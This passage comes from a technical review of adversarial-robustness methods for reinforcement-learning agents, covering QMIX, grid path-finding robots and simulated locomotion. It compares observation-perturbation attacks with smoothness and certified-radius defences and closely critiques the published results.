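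This greedy search can miss harm that requires two simultaneous changes. Suppose two robots hold a door open and either could do it alone. Changing one robot's action doesn't affect Q, so the search changes neither and returns a penalty of zero, even though the door would close if both let go. The search is exact for C = 1, which Bukharin and colleagues found sufficient in their experiments. For continuous actions, they replace the count of changed agents with a distance between joint actions and use gradient ascent.

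The penalty can also suppress information that the team needs. COMA measures how good each agent's action was by comparing the joint Q-value with the average over that agent's alternatives, and R_A shrinks these differences. If one robot's wrong turn causes a crash, a large penalty makes the critic underestimate the turn's effect. R_A suits teams in which no single agent should be indispensable, but it does not replace a penalty on observations.

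### Very large teams

In a swarm, a joint Q-function over all agents is impractical. Mean-field methods give each agent's Q-function a summary of the others, such as d, the distribution of states across the population. ERNIE's mean-field version perturbs this distribution:

R_W = max over W(d′, d) ≤ ε of Σₐ [Q(s, d′, a) − Q(s, d, a)]²

W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that agents would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In a population of 30, moving one agent by 3 metres gives a distance of 0.1 metres, and so does moving every agent by 0.1 metres. The budget therefore allows either a large error about one agent or small errors about all of them.

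Enforcing the limit exactly is difficult, so Bukharin and colleagues subtract λ_W W(d′, d) from the quantity that the search maximises. λ_W then determines how far the distribution moves, which can differ from state to state. A defender who needs a definite limit should measure W after the search. The penalty leaves the agent's own state s unperturbed, so defending against an attack on that part of its input still requires the ordinary penalty.

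### How an error passes through QMIX

QMIX's mixing network combines the utilities Qᵢ, the agents' Q-values for their chosen actions, into the joint value Q_tot, with weights that depend on the true state. If a perturbation changes one agent's utility by ΔQᵢ, then to first order

ΔQ_tot ≈ (∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ) ΔQᵢ

The derivative of the team's value with respect to an agent's utility is never negative. Suppose it is 0.1 for one agent and 2 for another. If the first agent's utility drops by 1, the team's value falls by 0.1, while a drop of only 0.2 in the second agent's utility lowers it by 0.4. Agents with equal margins between actions can therefore pose different risks to the team, and the derivative is a natural weight for each agent's penalty. However, Lee and colleagues warn that monotonic mixing can make value estimates unreliable for suboptimal actions, which are the ones an attacker tries to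 induce.

During training, a perturbation that alters an agent's utility Qᵢ also alters Q_tot through the mixer, and so affects the loss. After training, the agents act without the mixer, and the team loses reward only if the altered utilities change an agent's top-ranked action. Guo and colleagues merge these two effects when they argue that a perturbation alters Qᵢ and hence Q_tot, and that a change in Q_tot means a worse outcome for the team.

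In *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, QMIX teams were less robust to perturbed observations than teams trained with MAPPO, a multi-agent form of PPO, although the agents' networks had the same structure. The paper suggests that the mixer or the central critic may be the cause. The two algorithms also differ in how they explore and learn from data, so the comparison cannot isolate the mixer's effect.

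### The 2023 QMIX study

Guo and colleagues transferred four single-agent defences to QMIX and tested them on four small StarCraft maps:

- **FGSM training** exposes every agent to FGSM perturbations.
- **Policy regularisation** adds the ranking penalty to the QMIX loss.
- **ATLA** trains a second team, using MAPPO, that outputs a perturbation for each agent and earns the negative of the first team's reward.
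- **PA-AD** splits the attacker in two. A "director", itself a QMIX team, picks a harmful action for each agent, and an FGSM step then perturbs the observation to induce that action.

Their team version of the ranking penalty is

L_reg = Σᵢ max{ Σ over oᵢ of max over õᵢ and a ≠ a\* of [Qᵢ(õᵢ, a) − Qᵢ(õᵢ, a\*)], −c }

where õᵢ is a perturbed version of agent i's observation oᵢ and a\* is its best action on the clean one. They set c = 10 and started from a trained QMIX team. The penalty weight was 0 for the first half of the robust training and 0.1 for the second.

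As printed, the formula sums over the observations before applying the limit −c, so safe decisions can cancel out a dangerous one. Suppose a\* leads by 0.2 in 99 observations, but a rival leads by 5 in the hundredth. The sum is −14.8, which is below −10, so the penalty has no gradient and does not correct the dangerous decision. Applying the limit to each observation would avoid this, but c would then have to be much smaller, because the highest return in these games is 20 and demanding a lead of 10 could force the utilities far from realistic values.

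The budget was 0.2 on three maps and 0.05 on 2s3z. Ordinary teams trained for 205,000 steps and defended teams for 405,000. Each cell gives the win rate without an attack, followed by the win rate under the strongest of the FGSM, ATLA and PA-AD attacks.

| Training | 2m_vs_1z | 3m | 3s_vs_3z | 2s3z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 100% → 0% | 98% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 2% |
| FGSM | 87% → 85% | 92% → 77% | 100% → 84% | 100% → 94% |
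| Policy regularisation | 100% → 77% | 34% → 82% | 100% → 82% | 98% → 95% |
| ATLA | 53% → 0% | 90% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 3% |
| PA-AD | 100% → 98% | 100% → 90% | 100% → 90% | 100% → 95% |

PA-AD did best overall. Guo and colleagues applied the policy regularisation penalty while FGSM was perturbing the observations, so the relevant comparison is with FGSM training alone, not with ordinary QMIX, which policy regularisation beat by a wide margin. The penalty added little to FGSM training. Its worst result was lower on two maps and higher on the other two, and with 32 games in each test round, differences of a few points mean little.

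The penalty failed on 3m. The regularised team won 97% of its games under FGSM but only 34% on clean observations, apparently because it had specialised in attacked observations. If the penalty had kept each agent's action the same on clean and perturbed observations, the two win rates would have been close.

ATLA failed for a different reason. Its attacker had to output a number for every entry of every agent's observation, and gradients exploded during training. This made the attack weak, and ordinary QMIX still won 74% to 90% of its games against it on three of the maps. Teams trained against this attack lost nearly every game under FGSM.

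### Later tests on value-based teams

Lee and colleagues compared ERNIE with other defences for QMIX on six StarCraft maps, training each for 10 million steps. Their FGSM attack perturbed one random agent per step with a budget of 0.1. Under this attack, ordinary QMIX won an average of 74% of its games across the maps, ERNIE won 85%, teams trained with Gaussian noise on one agent's observation won 87%, and FGSM-trained teams won 97%. ERNIE's search for the worst perturbation therefore brought no visible advantage over random noise. All four won about 97% of their games on clean observations.

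The comparison favours the FGSM-trained teams, because they were trained on the same attack used in the test. The attack was also mild, since it lowers the utility of the chosen action without necessarily raising that of another action. Even so, the comparison gives someone defending a QMIX team little reason to use a penalty instead of training on attacked observations. They could also use both, provided that some of the training data stays clean.

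### Signs of trouble and what to do

A sudden fall in the policy's entropy, which measures how random its choices are, is an early warning. When Ahmed's attacker used the policy's current weights, entropy dropped below 0.2 nats within a few iterations. With two actions, 0.2 nats is roughly a 95–5 split, which leaves little exploration. Computing the attacks on a frozen earlier version of the policy solved the problem.

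If the team does better under attack than on clean observations, as on 3m, it needs more clean data in training. It can get this data if the main reinforcement-learning loss is kept on clean observations or if only part of each minibatch is perturbed.

If clean performance never rises, the defence may have started too early or too strongly. Starting from a trained team and phasing in the penalty both help. Lee and colleagues raise the maximum probability of their action attack by 10% only when the team's success rate is at least 80%. If agents act on perturbed observations during play, attacking fewer agents is another remedy.

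In some runs, the penalty and clean return repeatedly fall and rise together. The first things to try are smaller policy updates and the Stackelberg term. If the attacker is also a network, it can learn at a different speed from the policy, and *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) mentions a training method with two such timescales as a route to convergence. Value-based teams should compute their learning targets with a slowly updated copy of the network.

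When a learned attacker's gradients explode, it needs a smaller attack space, which PA-AD provides, or a smoother policy to attack. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), a single-agent study, found that training against a learned attacker worked well on a simulated robot with 111 observed numbers only with regularisation. One possible reason, according to the paper, is that the attacker learns through the agent's policy, so a jagged policy gives it a poor training signal. Guo and colleagues limited the size of ATLA's gradients, but the trained teams still performed badly.

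If the gaps between utilities in QMIX keep growing after returns have levelled off, the ranking penalty requires too large a gap, and c should be lowered. If the Stackelberg term is exactly zero in every update, the search is probably using sign steps or ending at a fixed corner of the budget, and the extra backward passes are wasted.

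## A complete recipe for robots sharing a grid

Ahmed's path-finding study combines most of the techniques described so far. It trains on attacked observations, adds two consistency penalties, one of them on a schedule, and finishes with a certified-radius term. Four robots share a single policy network trained this way. The defended teams did far better in the hardest test, but the experiments do not show which part of the recipe was responsible.

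### The task and the attacker's room to move

The robots move in *POGEMA*, a grid simulator that Skrynnik, Andreychuk and colleagues (2022) built for path-finding with local views. At each step a robot moves to a neighbouring cell or waits, and a robot whose move would cause a collision stays where it is. Ahmed uses 8×8 maps with 10% of cells blocked, and each episode lasts up to 64 steps. The map, starting cells and goals change every episode.

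Each robot receives three 5×5 grids centred on itself. One marks obstacles, one marks the other robots, and one marks the robot's own goal. If the goal is outside the grid, a mark on the grid's edge shows its direction. All 75 entries are 0 or 1.

The network has two convolutional layers with 32 and 64 channels, then a layer of 128 units. It has no memory. One output gives probabilities for the five actions and another estimates value, so the critic uses the same local observation as the policy. After training, each robot takes its most probable action.

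Each entry starts at 0 or 1 and must stay within that range, so it can move in only one direction. If the directions that FGSM picks are unrelated to the entries' values, clipping cancels about half of the moves and half the predicted rise in loss. With ε = 0.2, the attacker can still lower the real goal's entry from 1 to 0.8 and raise the other 24 cells of the goal grid to 0.2 each, which adds false signals totalling 4.8.

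Rounding each entry to the nearer of 0 and 1 is a much simpler defence and would stop this attack completely, because it restores the clean observation exactly for any ε below 0.5. None of the policies Ahmed compares does this. Ahmed argues that a small l∞ budget covers sensor errors and reflections, but a falsely detected obstacle changes an entry by 1, five times a budget of 0.2. The study is more useful as a test of smoothness training for robots whose observations include distances or speeds, which rounding cannot restore.

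### The first recipe

Ahmed first trains a policy with ordinary PPO until its clean success rate levels off near 96%. One copy of this policy is frozen and used to generate the training attacks. Another copy is the starting point for the defended policy, which Ahmed calls Adv-PPO.

During each update, every stored observation has a 30% chance of receiving an FGSM or PGD perturbation with a budget of 0.15. The loss on this mixture is

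L = L_PPO + 0.5 L_V − 0.01 H + 0.8 R_noise + κ R_worst

L_V is the error of the value estimate and H is the policy's entropy. R_noise is the random-noise consistency penalty, R_worst is the worst-case consistency penalty, and κ is the weight on R_worst.

Attacking the current policy made its entropy collapse, probably because extreme confidence is the easiest protection against an attack that adapts after every update. Generating attacks from a frozen older policy prevents this collapse, but the perturbations then exploit the old policy's weaknesses, which the new one may no longer share. The worst-case penalty compensates by searching for the worst case against the current policy.

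That search takes five steps within a budget of 0.15, while the random-noise penalty limits each noise entry to between −0.08 and 0.08. For small perturbations, both penalties grow with the square of the perturbation's size, so the narrower range alone makes the noise penalty about 3.5 times weaker. Its noise also points in random directions rather than the worst one, which weakens it much further, so the worst-case penalty should dominate even though both end up with a weight of 0.8.

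Ahmed keeps κ at zero for the first 5% of training, raises it linearly to 0.8 over the next 15%, and then holds it there. Ahmed's stated reason is that the policy must learn the task on clean inputs before it can handle a smoothness constraint. But Adv-PPO starts from a policy already trained on the task, and the perturbed samples and the noise penalty are active from the first update. The ramp may still help by avoiding a sudden change in the loss.

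The last part of the recipe is choosing which version of the policy to keep. Every four iterations, Ahmed tests the current version under FGSM and PGD attacks at budgets of 0.10 and 0.20, and keeps the version with the highest average success. This selected a later version than choosing by clean success, which usually returned an early, fragile one. The later version had slightly lower clean reward but a much better worst case.

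Each score comes from eight episodes per attack, or 128 robot journeys in total, so a difference of four journeys changes it by three points. Picking the highest of many scores therefore favours lucky versions. This luck does not carry over into the reported results because the final tests use different maps, although those tests do include the same two kinds of gradient attack.

### Fine-tuning for a wider margin

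The second recipe, Adv-PPO+MACER, starts from the strongest Adv-PPO checkpoint and adds the certified-radius term, which rewards policies whose top action stays the same under Gaussian noise. It also changes several other settings.

| Setting | Adv-PPO | Adv-PPO+MACER fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Training length | Same number of steps as the PPO baseline | 50,000 environment steps |
| Adam learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
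| Share of observations attacked | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on entropy | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Weight on the certified-radius term | None | 0.05 |
| Noise, target radius and noisy copies | None | σ = 0.10, radius 0.20, 4 copies |
| Warm-up of the certified-radius term | None | 20% of fine-tuning |

For PPO, Ahmed uses a discount factor of 0.95, an advantage-estimation parameter of 0.95, a clip width of 0.2, and four passes over the data in four minibatches. Anyone repeating the work should set the certified-radius weight and target explicitly, because the training script's defaults differ from the values used in the experiments.

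The certified-radius term gets its own gradient step, immediately after the main update on the same minibatch. Ahmed first tried adding the two losses together, but training became unstable because their scales are very different. Giving the term a weight of 0.30 or more also collapsed the policy's entropy within a few iterations, and the larger entropy bonus is meant to counter this.

If the extra certified-radius step has its own Adam optimiser, weighting its loss by only 0.05 barely reduces how far the parameters move, because Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size. Plain gradient descent, which Ahmed's printed update describes, avoids this problem.

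### What improved

Ahmed tests every policy in 21 settings. Ten are gradient attacks, five budgets each for FGSM and PGD. The other eleven are random faults: four strengths of Gaussian noise, four rates of salt-and-pepper noise (random entries set to 0 or 1), and three rates of channel dropout, which blanks whole grids. Each setting has 30 episodes, on the same maps for every policy.

| Policy | Clean success | Mean attacked success | Worst attacked success | Mean certified radius |
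|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 95.8% | 73.3% | 2.5% | 0.088 |
| Adv-PPO | 96.7% | 92.4% | 59.2% | 0.139 |
| Adv-PPO+MACER | 95.0% ± 0.8% | 94.8% ± 0.3% | 77.5% ± 6.0% | 0.141 ± 0.016 |
| MACER by later distillation | 59.2% | 65.0% | 8.3% | 0.183 |
| Adv-PPO+MACER by later distillation | 57.5% | 61.4% | 0.8% | 0.207 |

These percentages appear to count robots rather than teams. Thirty episodes with four robots give 120 journeys, and 95.8% is 115 of them. Counting teams, the nearest possible scores would be 93.3% and 96.7%. Skrynnik and colleagues define both measures, and the team version counts an episode as a success only if every robot reaches its goal. In the worst case, Adv-PPO's 59.2%, 49 robots failed, so at least 13 of the 30 teams failed, and possibly all of them.

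The paper is inconsistent about Adv-PPO's clean performance. The abstract reports a drop of one percentage point, while the introduction reports a rise to 96.7%. The results table supports the introduction, but by the same arithmetic the rise amounts to one more robot out of 120. Adv-PPO+MACER averaged one fewer robot than the baseline. Neither recipe measurably reduced clean performance on these maps.

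The certified-radius stage raised worst attacked success by 18.3 points but mean attacked success by only 2.4 (95% interval 0.4 to 4.9), because most settings had little left to gain. Outside its worst setting, Adv-PPO already averaged 94%, close to its clean score. An 18-point gain in one of the 21 settings adds less than a point to the mean, so the other settings must have improved slightly too. The interval, which comes from resampling the 21 settings, is further evidence of this. About 36% of resamples omit any given setting, so the interval would have reached zero if a single setting had produced the whole gain.

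The interval does not cover variation between training runs. Ahmed repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds and got worst-case scores of 72.5%, 75.8% and 84.2%, all above Adv-PPO's 59.2%. But all three runs started from the same Adv-PPO policy, which came from a single run, so their spread of ± 6.0 points measures how repeatable the fine-tuning is, not the whole recipe.

### Which attack caused the worst case

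The results table does not show which setting produced each worst score. In the conclusion, Ahmed attributes the undefended team's collapse to a small l∞ attack, but a separate test makes this uncertain. That test ran PGD from five random starting points, and Ahmed reports the lowest of the five success rates.

| Policy | PGD, ε = 0.20 | PGD, ε = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 72.5% | 42.5% |
| Adv-PPO | 79.2% | 68.3% |
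| Adv-PPO+MACER | 82.5% | 75.8% |

Even with five starts and ε = 0.30, PGD left the undefended team with 42.5% success. The 2.5% score must come from something else, such as FGSM, a larger PGD budget or one of the random faults.

FGSM may be the stronger attack. In an example episode with ε = 0.20, it left the undefended team with one robot out of four at its goal, while both defended teams got all four there. One-step FGSM would not normally beat ten-step PGD, and when it does, the longer search is often not working properly. But it could also happen without such a fault. A robot with no memory that stays in place on an unchanged grid receives the same observation again. FGSM then produces the same perturbation, and the robot repeats its mistake until the episode ends. PGD's random start can vary the mistake and, by chance, let the robot move again.

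Until the source of the 2.5% is clear, the PGD results are the safer measure of protection against deliberate l∞ attacks, although a better attack could lower them. The full recipe improves them by 10 points at ε = 0.20 and 33 points at ε = 0.30. Ahmed describes these gaps as an order of magnitude larger than the 3 to 8 point effect of the extra random starts, but the 10-point gap at ε = 0.20 is not that large.

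### Why later distillation failed

Ahmed also tried adding the certified-radius term after training. A student network learned to copy a finished policy on that policy's own journeys while minimising the certified-radius loss. The student copying Adv-PPO matched it almost perfectly on the training data, but the student's clean success rate was only 57.5%.

Ahmed's explanation is that the student soon reaches situations the teacher never visited. After one unusual move in a corridor, the student may see something unlike anything in its training data, and neither copying the teacher nor the smoothness loss has taught it what to do. When the smoothness loss is part of the main training, the policy trains on the observations that its own mistakes lead to.

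Jams may have made this worse. Both students did better on average under attack than on clean observations, which would make sense if they were getting stuck and the perturbations sometimes freed them. Classical planners have a similar problem in this simulator. Skrynnik and colleagues gave four robots on an 8×8 map a simple planner and raised its success from 82% to 90% by adding random waits whenever a robot moved back and forth between the same cells.

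Copying another policy can work if it happens during training. In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) trained single agents for a larger certified radius and found that adding the radius loss directly to Q-learning caused overestimated Q-values. They therefore use a reference network that learns from rewards and a main network that copies the reference network's action preferences while widening the gap between its own two highest Q-values. The two networks take turns acting in the environment, so the training data include situations the main network helped to create. Their agents achieved up to twice the certified return of earlier methods.

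### What the certificate covers

The certified radii in Ahmed's results apply only to the version of each policy that chooses actions by a vote over noisy copies of the observation, not to the version the robots use. Ahmed computed them on 1,500 observations, with 500 noisy copies each and a 0.1% chance of error. At those settings, a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only about 0.22, so the distilled student's 0.207 means its votes were nearly unanimous for almost all observations, including those where it chose bad actions.

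Adding such a vote to any of the policies reduced clean success to about 65%, so Ahmed recommends using the policies without the vote and treats the radius as a rough check on smoothness. The drop is odd because Adv-PPO+MACER kept at least 72.5% success in every noise setting. It happened possibly because standard certified voting abstains when the vote is close, which leaves a robot without an action.

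The radius is also small compared with the attacks. A radius of 0.141 covers an l∞ budget of only 0.016, for a single action at a single step.

Wang and colleagues certify the expected return over an entire episode instead. Suppose a single agent's return exceeds a threshold in 95% of episodes with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1. If the attacker's perturbations over the episode have a combined l2 length of 0.1, their bound guarantees that the return still exceeds the threshold in at least 74% of episodes. But an attack that moves all 75 entries by 0.2 for 64 steps has a combined length of about 14, and the guaranteed percentage falls to practically zero.

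### Which component did the work

No experiment removes the attacked samples, the noise penalty or the worst-case penalty separately, so the rise in worst attacked success from 2.5% to 59.2% can only be attributed to the whole first recipe, including its checkpoint selection. The defended policy also had a second round of training as long as the baseline's, and no undefended policy trained for the same total time. The closest thing to an ablation is Ahmed's comparison of checkpoints chosen by clean success with those chosen by attacked success. Its scores are unpublished, but it suggests that selection contributed a good deal.

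The evidence for the certified-radius term is weaker than the headline gain suggests, because fine-tuning also added training time, attacked more observations and raised the entropy bonus, any of which could have improved the worst case. The mean certified radius, which the term is meant to increase, went from 0.139 to 0.141, well within the variation between seeds. If the code follows the printed formula, which counts votes, the term has no useful gradient and the gain must come from the other changes. Repeating the fine-tuning with the term's weight set to zero would take little compute and settle the question.

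### Larger teams and stronger attackers

Ahmed acknowledges that all the results come from four robots on 8×8 maps and that stronger attacks may lower the scores. The study does not include a learned attacker, which could plan a sequence of mistakes to create a jam instead of trying to change each action separately.

The maps are also fairly open, with only 10% of cells blocked, so a robot can often go around a teammate that has made a mistake. The simulator's built-in 8×8 setting for four robots blocks 30%, and Skrynnik and colleagues call maps with fewer obstacles trivial. However, Ahmed's robots see only 5×5 cells instead of the built-in 11×11, which makes planning harder.

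*POGEMA* (Skrynnik, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2024), a later benchmark study, reports that real path-finding problems can involve hundreds or thousands of robots, and that most of the best learned path-finders combine a neural network with a search algorithm. Smoothing the network's response would not necessarily protect such a system, because an altered observation could also mislead the search.

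## Setting the penalty's strength and counting its cost

Two numbers set the strength of a smoothness penalty. The perturbation budget ε sets how far from the clean observation the penalty measures changes in the policy's output. The penalty weight λ sets how heavily training weighs those changes against return. If either is too small, the policy stays fragile, and if either is too large, the policy stops using information it needs. All the experiments in this section used a single agent, so they show how these settings affect a policy but not which values suit a team.

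### Choosing ε, then sweeping λ

For small perturbations, λ and ε are largely interchangeable. The worst-case KL penalty grows with ε², so doubling ε has about the same effect as quadrupling λ. This no longer holds for larger perturbations. If a policy's output is constant within 0.05 of an observation and changes abruptly just beyond that, a penalty with ε = 0.05 is zero at that observation, so raising λ has no effect there.

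The defender should choose the perturbation limit ε to match the threat, using the same norm and feature limits as the attack. The defender can then sweep the penalty weight λ over several orders of magnitude, including zero. Andam and colleagues tried 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 for the SA-PPO penalty, and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8 for WocaR-RL. These values don't transfer between methods because the penalties and losses have different scales. The length of λ∇R divided by the length of the gradient of L_RL is easier to compare, since it measures how strongly the penalty influences the weight updates relative to the RL loss.

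Each λ needs several training runs, because differences between random seeds can be larger than the effect of λ. Every run should also reach its full length, because stopping early understates how much the penalty reduces performance. When λ is fixed, Andam and colleagues raise ε from zero to its final value over the first 75% of training. At half the final ε, the penalty for the same policy is only about a quarter of its final size.

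### A task where smoothing cannot help

Suppose an agent should go left if its observation o is negative and right if it is positive, with o uniform between −1 and 1. A step policy always chooses correctly. A ramp policy of slope k goes right with probability 0.5 + ko, limited to the range 0 to 1. With slope 1, an agent that observes o = 0.2 goes the wrong way 30% of the time, and an attacker who shifts the observation to 0.1 raises that to 40%.

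The table gives the average error over all values of o, without an attack and under the worst shift of up to 0.1. The last two columns apply to four such agents, which have independent observations and must all choose correctly.

| Policy | Clean error | Attacked error | Gap | Team success, clean | Team success, all attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Ramp, slope 5 | 0.025 | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
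| Ramp, slope 1 | 0.125 | 0.18 | 0.055 | 0.59 | 0.45 |

Smoothing narrows the robustness gap only by making the clean result worse, because the step policy's attacked error is already 0.10, the lowest any policy can achieve. An agent that receives 0.05 cannot tell whether the true value is 0.15 or −0.05, so under any policy its probabilities of error in those two cases add up to at least 1. All true values between −0.2 and 0.2 can be paired in the same way. They make up a fifth of cases, and the agent gets at least half of them wrong on average.

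A defender who chose λ by the gap alone would pick the slope-1 ramp, which is the worst of the three policies both with and without an attack. The defender should instead compare the policies in the sweep directly on clean and attacked performance, using the team's success rate, because an error of 2.5% per agent looks harmless but lowers the success rate of a team of four by about ten percentage points.

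Smoothing hurts performance in this example because the agents sample their actions. If they always take their more probable action, all three policies behave like the step policy, and smoothing neither helps nor hurts.

### Where smoothing does help

Smoothing helps when the network is more sensitive than the task requires. Suppose the agent also receives a number u, which was zero throughout training, and goes right when o + 4u is positive. It makes no errors on clean observations. An attacker who can change each number by 0.1 can shift the sum by 0.5, which raises the error to 0.50. Removing the dependence on u brings the error under attack back to 0.10 and leaves the clean error at zero.

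Ordinary training does not penalise this dependence, because u never varies. A consistency penalty does, because its perturbed observations include nonzero values of u. Even a small λ can remove the dependence, since doing so does not lower return. Flattening the response to o lowers return and requires a larger λ. As λ increases, performance under attack may therefore rise at first with little loss of clean performance, and both may fall once the penalty suppresses information the agent needs.

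The path-finding study fits this account. Its features are all 0 or 1, so a change of 0.2 never makes a different action necessary, and Ahmed's defences did not measurably reduce performance on unperturbed observations.

### A conflict that training creates

In the threshold task, the two goals conflict because a small perturbation can hide which action is correct. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, published at ICLR 2026, rules out this conflict by assuming that perturbations never change the best action. Some policy is then optimal both with and without an attack, so in principle a defender loses no performance.

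The paper compares two objectives. Standard policy optimisation (SPO) maximises V^π(s), the value on clean observations. Adversarially robust policy optimisation (ARPO) solves

max over π of [ min over ν of V^(π∘ν)(s) ]

where π∘ν is the policy acting on observations that the adversary ν has altered. Both objectives have the same best policy under the paper's assumption, but policy-gradient training can stop at any point where the gradient vanishes. In practice, ARPO earned 32% to 72% less than SPO on clean observations.

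A two-state example from the paper shows how this can happen. In state A, the agent loses 0.1 per step if it rests and 0.45 if it pushes. In state B, it earns 0.5 per step with either action. Pushing in A gives a 30% chance of reaching B, and pushing in B usually keeps the agent there. Resting in either state almost always leads to A. With γ = 0.9 and an equal chance of starting in either state, always pushing is worth 1.03 and always resting is worth −0.65. Both policies ignore the observation, so no attack can affect them.

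Ordinary training can improve on always resting by first learning to push in B. Under attack, that first step lowers the return. Once the agent is more likely to push when it observes B, the attacker shows it B while it is in A, and A while it is in B. The agent then pushes in A, where pushing loses a lot of reward, and rests in B, where it should push to stay there. Pushing slightly more often in both states also lowers the return at first, so always resting is a trap for ARPO but not for SPO. In a simple example of this kind, about a third of starting policies ended in a trap.

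The proposed remedy, BARPO, uses a different adversary, which searches for the perturbation that most changes the policy's output, measured by KL divergence. A worst-case consistency penalty uses the same search, but BARPO trains the policy to earn a high return on the perturbed observation instead of penalising the change in output. The full method also includes the ordinary objective on clean observations.

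With this adversary, training can escape the trap in the two-state example. The adversary swaps the observations whenever the policy treats them differently, even if the swap helps the agent. The agent can then gain by pushing when it observes A, because the swap makes it push in state B. Once it does so reliably, it also gains by pushing when it observes B, and training can reach the best policy.

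The paper reports median performance for 17 agents trained per method on four simulated robots, including the four-legged Ant. Each cell below gives the return without an attack, then the lowest return across six attacks.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPO (ordinary PPO) | 3,081 → 79 | 4,662 → 336 | 5,048 → −213 | 5,381 → −3,107 |
| ARPO | 2,101 → 1,001 | 2,095 → 1,270 | 1,412 → 1,079 | 1,709 → 1,648 |
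| ARPO plus the clean objective | 3,699 → 1,130 | 4,206 → 2,496 | 4,997 → 1,086 | 5,390 → 1,185 |
| SA-PPO | 3,518 → 1,286 | 4,875 → 997 | 4,780 → 1,443 | 5,367 → 2,355 |
| BARPO, full method | 3,684 → 1,340 | 4,732 → 2,699 | 4,837 → 3,181 | 5,024 → 2,825 |

The large losses of return on clean observations come from training only against the strongest attacker, not from smoothness penalties. SA-PPO, which adds a consistency penalty to ordinary training, never fell more than 6% below PPO on clean observations. Adding the clean objective to ARPO also recovered most of the return it had lost. On HalfCheetah, this more than tripled the clean return and left the lowest return under attack almost unchanged. The lowest return under attack fell only on Ant.

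Replacing ARPO's adversary with BARPO's helped most on HalfCheetah and Ant, where BARPO's return under the worst attack was more than double that of ARPO with the clean objective. The gains were 19% on Hopper and 8% on Walker2d, though Walker2d returns varied by more than 1,000 points between episodes. The clean objective also lowered BARPO's return under the worst attack on Walker2d and HalfCheetah.

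These results do not prove that traps caused the clean losses. The robots have continuous actions, and their best action usually changes slightly with the state, so the perturbations in the tests probably break the paper's assumption. So some of ARPO's loss may come from a real conflict like the one in the threshold task.

The argument for using KL divergence also has a gap. The paper proves that when an attacker lowers the agent's value by gradient steps, the drop in value is at least proportional to the resulting KL divergence, as long as the divergence is small. This does not imply that the perturbation with the largest KL divergence does much harm. If two actions are equally good, that perturbation may only switch the agent from one to the other.

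### Adjusting λ during training

Andam and colleagues let training set λ. The defender chooses a tolerance η, the share of clean return that an attack may take away, and training solves

maximise J(π) subject to J(π) − J(π^wc) ≤ η|J(π_k)|

where π_k is the policy before the update. The gap on the left is hard to measure, so the method replaces it with an upper bound C based on the policy's total variation under attack. After each batch of episodes, it updates the weight:

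λ ← max(0, λ + ν(C − η|J(π_k)|))

Here ν is a learning rate. The weight λ rises while C exceeds the tolerated loss and falls when C is below it. Before applying λ, the method rescales the gradient of C to the same length as the gradient of the return, so at λ = 1 the two gradients contribute equally to the update.

The table compares RaC-SA, the version with the SA-PPO penalty, with the same penalty at a fixed λ. For each agent, the researchers trained a large population of attackers from three families, and the worst attacked return is the agent's lowest average return under those attackers.

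| Robot | Weight | Clean return | Worst attacked return | Tolerated loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Fixed | 4,903 | 3,796 | None set | 23% |
| HalfCheetah | Adaptive | 4,983 | 4,802 | 50% | 4% |
| Hopper | Fixed | 3,555 | 1,129 | None set | 68% |
| Hopper | Adaptive | 2,276 | 1,074 | 20% | 53% |
| Walker2d | Fixed | 6,129 | 401 | None set | 93% |
| Walker2d | Adaptive | 5,763 | 3,866 | 10% | 33% |

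On Walker2d, the adaptive weight lowered clean return by 6% and raised the worst attacked return almost tenfold. On HalfCheetah, it raised both. On Hopper, it lowered both but narrowed the gap between them, as the slope-1 ramp did in the threshold task. Andam and colleagues describe the attacked returns on Hopper as very close but do not discuss the 1,280-point drop in clean return. A limit on the gap can favour this outcome, because lowering the clean return is one way to meet it. Setting a minimum attacked return instead would avoid this problem.

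The tolerance also did not control the actual loss. The Walker2d agent lost 33% with a 10% tolerance, while the HalfCheetah agent lost 4% with a 50% tolerance. The tolerances in the table come from matching the agents' scores to a separate sensitivity test. Some mismatch is expected because the test measures whole-episode returns, while the constraint uses discounted returns.

The overshoot is more likely due to the looseness of C. For RaC-SA, C falls below the tolerated loss only if the average total variation is at most η(1−γ)/2, even when the policy earns the largest possible return. With η = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, a common choice, that limit is 0.001, so an attack could change at most about one decision in a thousand. If the policy never meets this limit, λ keeps rising to its cap, which the researchers tuned between 0.05 and 1. The published training curves show returns but not λ, so we cannot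 tell from them whether this happened.

The sensitivity test used only Robust SARSA, an attack that learns the agent's action values and steers the agent towards bad actions. RaC-Radial is the adaptive version that combines the RADIAL and SA-PPO penalties.

| Method | Robot | η = 10% | η = 20% | η = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RaC-SA | HalfCheetah | 4,476 | 4,435 | 4,802 |
| RaC-SA | Hopper | 1,057 | 1,226 | 610 |
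| RaC-SA | Walker2d | 4,858 | 4,564 | 1,679 |
| RaC-Radial | HalfCheetah | 888 | 4,680 | 3,769 |
| RaC-Radial | Hopper | 1,396 | 1,526 | 1,151 |
| RaC-Radial | Walker2d | 4,849 | 4,783 | 3,599 |

Andam and colleagues find that a 20% tolerance is the most consistent choice and avoids the worst failures. But the RaC-SA agents in the main comparison used a different tolerance on each robot, so the method still needs tuning. It replaces λ with a tolerance, a learning rate and a cap.

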